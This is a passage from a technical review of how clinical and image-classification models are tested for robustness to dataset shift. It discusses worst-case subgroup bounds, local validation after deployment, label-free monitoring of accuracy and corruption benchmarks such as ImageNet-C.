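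Subbaswamy and colleagues applied their method to models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors tend to order tests for patients who already look ill, so the order itself is a clue to the diagnosis. A model that relies on this clue may fail at a hospital where doctors order tests differently.

The data covered 278,947 emergency visits over four years at Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. The team trained two random forests on the same vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. The classical model used ordinary training. For the robust model, the team gave more weight to patients whose test orders were unusual for their age, sex and disease status, which meant an order was no longer a clue to sepsis. The team evaluated both models on 10,000 patients held out from training.

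At Hospital A, 11% of patients had a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. To interpret α, the researchers converted it into the largest share of patients who could have the test after a shift of that size, which is roughly 11% divided by 1 − α. Medical experts thought no hospital would plausibly test more than 50%, which corresponds to α = 0.79. The researchers called a model unsafe if its accuracy fell below about 97.9%, the accuracy of a rule that never diagnoses sepsis.

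| α | Largest share tested | Classical model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | Safe | Safe |
| 0.53 | 23% | Safe | Safe |
| 0.65 | About 31% | Reaches the threshold | Safe |
| 0.79 | 50% | Unsafe | Safe up to this point |

The robust model's worst-case accuracy was higher at almost every α. But when the search could also change the patients' demographics and disease status, the two models had nearly the same worst-case accuracy, and both became unsafe after even a small shift. A reviewer who ran only this broader search would have rejected both. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the robust model is safe under changes in test ordering but not under broad changes in the patient population.

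They then checked one prediction against a second hospital in the same network. Hospital B had patients of similar ages and tested 23% of them, which corresponds to α = 0.53. The classical model's accuracy there was almost exactly the worst-case accuracy estimated from Hospital A's patients. This is encouraging, but it is one model at one hospital, and the hospitals differed in sepsis rates as well as test ordering. The higher rate at Hospital B, 2.8%, would alone lower the accuracy of a model that missed every case by 0.7 points, and with a threshold of 97.9%, even a few tenths of a point matter.

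The threshold is the weakest part of the study. A model can reach it while missing every patient with sepsis, so staying above it does not make a model clinically safe. The same threshold is too strict for the broader search. At α = 0.79, sepsis could become almost five times as common and affect 10% of patients, and the rule that never diagnoses it would then be only 90% accurate. Both models may have failed that search more because of the threshold than because of their own weaknesses.

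### Choosing how small a subgroup to protect

Li and colleagues suggest basing the subgroup size on a real group that the developer wants to protect. One of their examples is warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. In their data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the total, so they propose a subgroup size of 5%. The bound then covers every group at least that large, including combinations of attributes that nobody thought to check.

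A developer can also set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest subgroup size at which the worst-case loss stays within it. In the three-type example, a maximum error of 0.20 gives a size of about 44%, so every subgroup at least that large has an error within the limit.

On data from 4,788 warfarin patients, a linear regression did about as well as three more complicated models, even in the worst 5%, which is a good reason to use the simpler model. But the loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the average. A better model might not reduce that loss, since some patients' doses may be hard to predict from anything in their records. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* notes that the best achievable performance differs between subgroups, so a high loss does not show that a better model exists. The four warfarin models performed similarly,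 which suggests that much of the loss was unavoidable with those records.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of choosing between models with equal ordinary scores. Li and colleagues compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images taken up to 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. However, a model based on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had the lowest worst-case loss over subgroups defined by details such as location and cloud cover. The team then tested all four on images from 2016 to 2018.

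| Model | Average loss, to 2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

Choosing by the worst-case estimate identified the best model for later images without using any of those images, while choosing by the average loss did not. But this was a single choice among four models, and the researchers had included CLIP because earlier work had found it unusually robust. A trial with many models whose robustness nobody knew beforehand would be better evidence.

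### Shifts that a person can judge

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that a subgroup size is hard to judge and can allow absurd shifts. In their simulation, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. For any subgroup size below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The sepsis study is open to the same objection. The experts judged how many patients a hospital might test, but not which ones. At α = 0.79, the search could have left every patient with sepsis untested if at least 21% of them had no test originally.

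Thams and colleagues instead define a parametric robustness set, a family of shifts in which a few numbers control how each mechanism changes. For test ordering, they add δ₁ to the log-odds that a sick patient is tested and δ₀ to the log-odds for a healthy one. If both numbers must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, every hospital in the set tests at least about 62% of sick patients and at most about 38% of healthy ones, so even the worst hospital tests sick patients more often.

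Finding the worst δ by reweighting the test data is slow and unreliable, because a few cases with very large weights can dominate the result. Thams and colleagues use an approximation that is accurate for small shifts:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

They estimate g and H from the original data. For example, if testing changes equally for everyone, g is the covariance between the model's loss and whether a patient had the test, calculated among patients of the same age and disease status and then averaged across those groups.

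One test of the method used a network trained to classify gender from computer-generated faces, whose attributes could be controlled. The classifier was 91.2% accurate on faces with the original mix of attributes. Across 100 simulated test sets, the approximation found shifts that lowered accuracy to 87.4% on average, close to the predicted 86.3%. Direct reweighting predicted a drop to 82.1%, but the shifts it found were milder and lowered accuracy only to 88.9%. In one typical shift found by the approximation, the share of older women who were bald rose from 5% to 11%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92% to 87%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. A developer can use such a result to judge whether the shift is realistic and to see which associations the classifier depends on.

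This precision requires giving up part of the original aim, because someone must again name the mechanisms that may change, and only the strength of the changes stays unspecified. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts miss an important change, the estimated worst-case loss will be too low and may give false confidence.

Some researchers have recently also looked for limits that people can interpret. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) trains a model against the worst case allowed by a number Γ, which limits how far an unrecorded factor can change the odds that a patient receives a treatment. If a patient's records suggest a 50% chance of treatment and Γ is 2, the true chance can lie anywhere from one third to two thirds. Doctors may find Γ easier to discuss than a subgroup size, though they still have to choose its value.

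A developer who knows which population the model will serve may not need a worst-case bound. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates a model's expected loss in a particular target population before deployment, with a confidence interval. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead had in mind a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which must judge a model that many hospitals could adopt.

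### Inputs that no reweighting can produce

Worst-case subgroups and parametric robustness sets both reweight cases already in the test set, so neither can show how a model would handle a new kind of input. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that emergency department data cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care. Thams and colleagues say their method does not readily extend to changes in how images look when the recorded attributes stay the same.

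This limitation is serious for acquisition shift. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on scanner A and 10% on scanner B. Any mix of images from the two gives an error rate between 5% and 10%. If a hospital buys scanner C, whose images resemble neither, the error rate could be 40%, and no weighting of the old images would reveal it. Generated images of other scanners might, but only if they resemble what the real scanner produces.

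In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) let the search alter the inputs as well as their weights. They fix an unacceptable level of loss and find the smallest change to the data that reaches it. One parameter sets the penalty for moving an input, measured by squared distance, and another sets the penalty for changing its weight. If the penalty for moving inputs is infinite, the method only reweights the data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes measures of this type as more intuitive than a worst-case risk because they don't require the size of the shift to be set beforehand. Someone must still choose the penalties and then judge whether a shift of the size found is likely.

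Blanchet and colleagues tested their method on predictions of income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. It is less clear what distance should mean for scans. A new scanner might brighten every pixel, which moves the image a long way but may not affect the diagnosis. A tiny change designed to fool the model could reverse the diagnosis. When the loss is the error rate, the method moves a case the shortest distance that produces a wrong answer. Like the tailored shift that D'Amour and colleagues derived, the resulting shift may be far too pessimistic for a real scanner.

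Robustness to the shifts in the training data may not help with other shifts. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compared methods for predicting gene activity. Two methods that protect against shifts seen in training did best when the test shifts went in the same directions. When some directions were new, both did worse than ordinary least squares, which has no protection against shift. A predictor designed for unseen directions kept a fairly stable error as the shifts grew stronger, but it relies on a linear model, and a neural network applied to scans from a new machine is far from linear.

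## The view that testing must continue after deployment

A hospital may buy a new scanner two years after it installs a model, and neither a stress test nor a worst-case bound from before deployment can use that scanner's images. People who hold this view therefore treat every earlier result as provisional. They want each hospital to check the model on its own patients before switching it on, and to repeat the check for as long as the model is in use.

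### Why no model stays validated

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good result at a new hospital describes only that hospital in that period, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

One example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital. Its pooled AUC was 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new group of patients, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number of deaths that the model predicted.

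Some differences in measurement are hard to foresee. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. A later survey found that some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A developer is unlikely to include such differences in a list of shifts to test.

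EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, became less well calibrated over time. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk in 2001 was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 the figures were 7.6% and 2.8%, so predicted risk had risen from 1.4 to 2.7 times actual mortality. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

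Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, object to relying on external validation, which tests a model on data from outside its training population. Researchers often pick those data because they are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will serve. The letter proposes recurring local validation instead:

1. Test the model on the hospital's past records.
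2. Run it in silent mode, in which it makes predictions that staff do not act on, and compare these with the eventual diagnoses.
3. Fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period.
4. Put it into use, and repeat the test at intervals.

Software companies already work this way. *All models are local* (2023), the group's longer preprint, gives the example of a sepsis model from Epic, which sells hospital record systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, using data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64, and Epic announced that it would fit the next version to each hospital's patients. The case supports local testing but not abandoning external validation, since independent external studies exposed the weakness.

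### Labels, cost and harm

Recurring validation needs local labels, and *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) recommends it only where hospitals have them. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smallest outcome category. If 2% of the people at a screening clinic have cancer, a study there needs about 5,000 people to include 100 cases. A clinic that sees 250 people a week would take 20 weeks to reach that number, plus the time to confirm each diagnosis. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) warns that limited resources can make it hard to assemble a large enough sample.

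Silent mode protects patients when a hospital first installs a model, but if a software update alters the images a year later, the model's errors may harm patients before anyone has the labels needed to detect them.

The labels can also be misleading once doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents half the complications. The hospital then records 15 complications instead of 30, and the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. If the hospital recalibrated the model to match its records, the model would give these patients a 15% risk, and doctors might then stop treating them.

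Fine-tuning is also risky because each update produces a new model. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments suggest that the new model could behave differently from the old one even if both score the same on the ordinary test. The hospital would have to repeat its stress tests as well as its accuracy check after each update.

*From bedside to bench* accepts that no tool is ever fully validated, but notes that validation after deployment has its own difficulties. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review of models for lung complications around surgery, takes a middle position. It would let a hospital that builds a model for its own use rely on local tests and a silent period, but considers tests at other institutions particularly important if the model will be used elsewhere. This seems sensible, because local tests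 measure how well a model works at the hospital that built it, not whether it will work at others.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If labels arrive late, a hospital or company can try to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone, together with an older reference set that has labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones:

estimated loss = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_ref(x).

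If a type of input is now twice as common, each reference case of that type counts double. This reweighting is correct if P(y given x) has not changed and the reference set contains every type of input that now occurs. The method reweights cases as a worst-case bound does, but takes the weights from the new inputs instead of searching for the most harmful weights.

Confidence-based methods estimate accuracy as the average probability the model assigns to its chosen answers. This works only if the model is well calibrated, and calibration often fails on data from a new source, as it did for the skin cancer network that Young and colleagues tested on veterans' photographs.

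Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption, that the recorded inputs changed while the people and their labels stayed the same. It pairs reference cases with new ones so that the total change in the inputs is as small as possible, then gives each new case the label of the reference case it was paired with.

An example shows how much the assumption matters. A music service has a model that predicts churn, or which users will not renew their subscriptions. Last month 20% of users were inactive, and 60% of them left. Among active users, 5% left. The model predicts that inactive users will leave and active ones will stay, so it was wrong about 12% of users. This month 60% of the records show no activity. Many users may have lost interest, or a failed join may have replaced the activity in a random half of the records with zero.

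| | Users lost interest | The join failed |
|---|---|---|
| Records that show no activity | 60% | 60% |
| Users who are really inactive | 60% | 20% |
| Users who will leave | 38% | 16% |
| True error rate | 26% | 48% |
| Estimate from importance weighting | 26% | 26% |
| Estimate from confidence | 26% | 26% |
| Estimate from optimal transport | 48% | 48% |

Lower readings at a hospital could mean sicker patients or a different scanner. If the records look identical in both cases, any method that uses only the records and last month's labels must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) cites theorems showing that it is impossible in general to predict a model's loss of accuracy without labels.

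### Using records of what went wrong

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, ran a similar comparison on real data from a music streaming service. They imitated a change in behaviour by including more users with low activity, and a failed join by setting the activity to zero in a random half of the records. A third test combined the two. They estimated the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted leavers who leave and the share of actual leavers whom the model identifies. The table gives the mean absolute error of each estimate over 30 random draws.

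| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held. When the assumption failed, the company would have done better to assume that F1 had not changed. That was also the best guess when both changes happened together, possibly because their effects on F1 partly cancelled out.

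The inputs cannot separate the two causes, so Leest and colleagues add information from the data pipeline. Many data systems can log whether a join succeeded for each record, how old a stored value is, and which version of a program produced it. Their method uses these logs in four steps:

1. Find out which faults affected the new data, and how often.
2. Introduce the same faults, at the same rate, into the labelled reference data.
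3. Reweight the reference data to match the current users, using only values that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the result and score it against the known labels.

In the example above, if the log showed that half the joins had failed, the company would erase the activity from half of last month's records. The intact records from this month would show that only 20% of users were inactive, so the company would not need to reweight, and the estimated error would be 48%. If the log showed no failed joins, the company would only reweight, and the estimate would be 26%. Repeating the calculation with one fault repaired shows how much accuracy that repair would recover.

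Leest and colleagues tested the method on the twelve datasets of the public benchmark TableShift and on data about music subscriptions, taxi trips and loan defaults. The populations in these datasets already differed between the reference set and the new data. The researchers then simulated six kinds of fault, including missing values, failed joins, out-of-date values and changed conversion rules. The table gives some of the errors in estimated F1, in percentage points.

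| Data | Simulated fault | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Four-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | Missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Music subscriptions | Missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Music subscriptions | Out-of-date values | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Loan defaults | Missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The four-step method was usually the most accurate, but not on the loan data. For music subscriptions, it removed about two-fifths of the error from missing values. An average error of 6.8 points is still too large to distinguish reliably between a loss of 5 points of F1 and no loss.

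A simulation of twelve weeks in use suggests the method may be more valuable for deciding what to repair. The labels arrived 37 days late, and five faults developed over time. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the pipeline coded payment types would have helped the most. In week 12, updating the old activity data would have lowered F1. However, the method missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled for reasons the team did not establish. The fall was unrelated to the simulated faults, so no log recorded its cause.

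In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues specified which faults had occurred and supplied the data to reproduce them. When four faults occurred together and only some were specified, the method's errors were larger, though it still helped. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that it works on real incidents. They also used only tabular data, where it is easy to reproduce a missing column by erasing it from old records. A hospital cannot easily turn its old scans into the images that a new scanner would have produced.

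### Detecting a shift and identifying its type

Engineers often monitor the inputs instead of estimating accuracy, and raise an alarm when recent data differ from older data. Leest and colleagues report that these alarms correlate only weakly with real losses of accuracy. Mougan and colleagues explain why this method produces both false alarms and missed changes. False alarms occur because an input the model doesn't use can change greatly without affecting its predictions. Changes are missed when the relation between inputs shifts but each input keeps the same distribution. In one of their simulations, the correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2, and tests on each input separately detected no change in 50,000 samples (p = 0.33 and 0.60).

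One proposal is to monitor explanations, meaning how much each input contributes to each prediction. This easily detected the changed correlation (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁰). But it detects changes in how the model behaves, which may not reduce accuracy, and it can miss losses of accuracy. For example, if doctors adopt a new definition of a disease and the images stay the same, the explanations will stay the same too, but the model will be wrong about more patients.

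For medical images, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* compared two kinds of detector on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. One compares the model's outputs on old and new images. The other compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents the images, by calculating

average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

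The result is near zero if the two sets come from the same distribution. Output tests were better than embedding tests at finding changes in how common a disease was, but they missed most scanner changes. With 250 new mammography exams, they detected 25% of the scanner changes, while tests on embeddings from trained networks detected at least 80%. Networks trained without labels gave the best embeddings, probably because a network trained to diagnose a disease discards details that don't help with that diagnosis. Using both tests together worked best overall. When there was no shift, the false alarm rate was usually about 5%, so a hospital that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

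To identify the cause of an alarm, the method estimates the new prevalence of the disease from the model's outputs, resamples the reference images to match, and compares the embeddings again. If the difference disappears, the change in prevalence explains the shift. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and a second comparison of the outputs shows whether prevalence changed too. With 500 images, the method correctly identified an average of 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner changes. It needed 1,000 images to reach 85% for combined shifts.

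These are good results for a method that requires no new labels, but the tests used shifts created by resampling existing datasets, and they measured whether the method identified the right shift, not whether accuracy had fallen when it raised an alarm. The method also cannot distinguish acquisition shift from population shift. It classes both a new scanner and a change in the ratio of men to women as changes in the images, although only one might require a correction.

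### Correcting scores after a scanner change

A model can still rank patients correctly on a new scanner while giving all of them higher or lower scores. The threshold for calling a patient back then produces too many false alarms or misses too many cancers. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, correct this without labels by matching the distribution of new scores to that of the reference scores:

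corrected score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(score)),

where F is the share of scores at or below a given value. If a score of 0.7 on the new scanner is higher than 90% of recent scores, and 0.5 was higher than 90% of the reference scores, the method replaces 0.7 with 0.5. The order of patients does not change, so neither does the AUC.

The team set a breast cancer model's threshold on images from scanner A, then tested the model on images from three unfamiliar scanners. They measured performance with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

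| Scanner | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On scanners C and D, the correction largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. The index does not show this because it adds the two together. The large gain on scanner B may not be due to the scanner alone, since its images came from Hungary and all the others from Britain. About 250 cases from the new scanner were enough for the correction. The team also simulated a gradual change of scanner and a software update that sharpened the images. In both simulations, refitting the correction each week to the previous two weeks of scores kept the balance close to its target.

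This correction harmonises the model's scores, and it has the same weakness as ComBat. Suppose a model flags 90% of people with a disease and 10% of those without. Where 2% of people are ill, it flags 11.6% of everyone tested. At a clinic where 10% are ill, it should flag 18%, but the correction would force the rate back to 11.6%, probably making the model miss ill people it would otherwise have caught. Roschewitz and colleagues state that the method assumes roughly constant prevalence and a preserved AUC, and they advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. A hospital could run the identification method first, though that is sometimes wrong too.

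Medical regulation also limits changes to a model in use. Youssef and colleagues welcome newer regulatory frameworks that make frequent updates possible. Roschewitz and colleagues are more cautious, because regulators strictly control changes to a device they have cleared. Some rules allow a "change protocol", which the manufacturer negotiates with the regulator and which must include human oversight. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. They do not see the correction as a substitute for regular audits. A protocol agreed in advance suits foreseeable events such as a new scanner model, but it is less useful for unforeseen causes, because the manufacturer cannot describe the right response beforehand.

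## Whether simulated variation predicts failure on real new sources

Monitoring finds a failure only once the new source is in use. A developer who has no images from that source can look for the failure earlier by altering existing test images and scoring the model on them. The labels remain valid as long as the alteration does not hide or change what the image shows, so the test requires little more than computing time. But it is useful only if models that fail on the altered images also fail on images from real new sources, and researchers have disagreed about that since at least 2020.

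### Corruption suites

D'Amour and colleagues found large differences between copies of one network when they tested them on ImageNet-C, the standard collection of altered photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich created the collection by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's test images (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, 2019).

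| Category | Corruptions | Examples of real causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A camera that is moving or out of focus |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens, changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a small image, saving it in a compressed format |

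Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, the 2012 network. If E(f, s, c) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of a model's corruption errors over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean photographs. Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog, from mildest to most severe, are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and a newer network's are 20 points lower at every level. The rates sum to 350 for AlexNet and 250 for the newer network, so the newer network's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. But if its error on clean photographs is also 20 points lower, at 24% instead of 44%, fog raises both networks' error rates by the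 same amount, and the relative corruption error is 100%.

In 2019, ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, but by the relative measure, robustness had declined slightly since AlexNet. Those scores are now out of date, but the test's rules still matter. Developers may train on other distortions, but they are discouraged from training on the 15 in the test and should say so if they do.

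### Photographs taken under controlled conditions

Software alters an image after the camera has recorded it, so it can't restore detail that the sensor never captured. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, therefore varied the recording conditions. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen and photographed the screen with the room lights on or off, using different sensor sensitivities (ISO), shutter speeds and apertures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

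With the lights on, ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 4.5% to 79.0% depending on the camera settings. Automatic exposure, which is tuned for human viewers, lowered the accuracy of every model tested. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these models.

| Model | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | Average over manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 |
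| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 |

In these 2024 results, accuracy on the original images was only a rough guide to accuracy under new camera settings. EfficientNet-B0 beat ResNet-50 by 2 points on the original images and by 19 with automatic exposure. SwinV2-B was more accurate than EfficientNet-B3 on the original images but slightly less accurate with automatic exposure. Newer models may do better.

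Baek and colleagues also tested whether training against software corruptions helps with real ones. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation, including AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix blends randomly altered copies of an image, while DeepAugment distorts an image by passing it through a neural network with scrambled internals.

| Fine-tuning | Original photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
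|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, plus colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with half the images from the studio camera | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised scores by nearly 6 points on ImageNet-C but lowered them by 1.3 points on ImageNet-ES. The fall may be due to chance, since the test images come from only 1,000 originals, but a developer who relied on ImageNet-C would have expected a gain. Photographs from the studio did help, but they were taken with the same camera and screen, in the same room, as the test images, so they may not help with a different camera.

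A screen also emits light, unlike most objects. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a later dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, that uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) starts from the principle that no fixed camera setting is best for every scene and proposes adjusting the camera to the scene and the model.

### Perturbations withheld from developers

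Once a test is public, developers can train on alterations that resemble it. Testers can prevent this by holding some alterations back. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image computed to make a model err. Researchers usually defend a model by training it on attacked images, and often then test it against the same type of attack. Kang's team instead assembled six attacks for testing only, including fog, snow, warping and changes to JPEG encoding, all optimised to cause mistakes.

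The score for attack A compares model M with the best defence that training on A itself could provide:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ accuracy(M, A, εₖ) / Σₖ best accuracy(A, εₖ),

where ε₁ to ε₆ are six strengths of the attack. If a model averages 40% accuracy over the six strengths and a model trained on that attack would average 60%, the score is 67. The mean over the six withheld attacks is the mUAR. The table shows some results for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. An L∞ attack limits the change to any single pixel, and an L2 attack limits the total change across the image.

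| Training | Accuracy on clean images | UAR, L∞ attack | mUAR, withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| On moderate L∞ attacks | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| On strong L∞ attacks | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| On L2 attacks | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on stronger L∞ attacks made the model look safer against L∞ attacks but left it more vulnerable to the withheld attacks. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would have chosen the wrong model. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together doubled the computation and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

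The results are old, and they don't predict failures at a new hospital, because variation between scanners isn't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their new attacks had little effect on classifiers. The more useful lesson for other kinds of shift is to keep some perturbations out of development and use them only for testing. But the team published its code, so this test depends on developers choosing not to use those perturbations during development.

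### Evidence that robustness to corruptions does not transfer

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest comparison of simulated and real shifts. It evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including software corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven datasets of unmodified images, such as ImageNetV2 and video frames. To separate robustness from general accuracy, it measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its accuracy on unshifted images predicts.

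Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave little or no benefit on the real datasets. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but even the best model trained this way reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5.

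Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift when a developer adds a technique to a given model, because a technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model less accurate under shift. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a plain ResNet-50. Adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy too much for the extra robustness to offset.

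The correlation of 0.24 is good evidence against using ImageNet-C as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence about whether it predicts failure on new cameras. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and Recht and colleagues traced most of its difficulty to how people selected them, so resistance to noise or blur was unlikely to help much. The models that stood out on ImageNetV2 also gained only 1 or 2 points, which left little to predict. Taori's team adds that the result is for averages over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were more predictive, although training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on the real datasets.

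### Augmentation and resemblance

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) explains why a model can do well on one set of corruptions and badly on another. Developers usually leave the test corruptions out of training, but other alterations used in training can look much like them. For example, overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph produces something like motion blur. In a small experiment, training with shifts and rotations improved accuracy on blurred images, while training with colour changes did not.

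To measure resemblance, the team passed images through a trained network before and after an alteration *t* and averaged the change in the network's last hidden layer, written f(t). The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where *a* runs over a large sample of the scheme's alterations and *c* over examples of the corruption. The formula takes the closest alteration, not the average one, because a network needs only a few similar examples. When the team mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 training schemes on CIFAR-10, smaller distances went with lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

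The team then built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, with severities that made them equally hard for a network with standard training. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

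Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to small squares of the image, lowered error by about 9 points on ImageNet-C but only 1 on the new corruptions. Augmentation therefore helps mainly with corruptions that resemble it, though more of the gain carried over with broader schemes. On the new corruptions, DeepAugment with AugMix kept more than half of its 17-point gain from ImageNet-C, lowering error by 31 points on one kind of striped noise but only about 2 on a pattern called inverse sparkles. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the smaller gains on the new corruptions, because five models whose robustness came mostly from other sources, such as more training data, showed no consistent loss.

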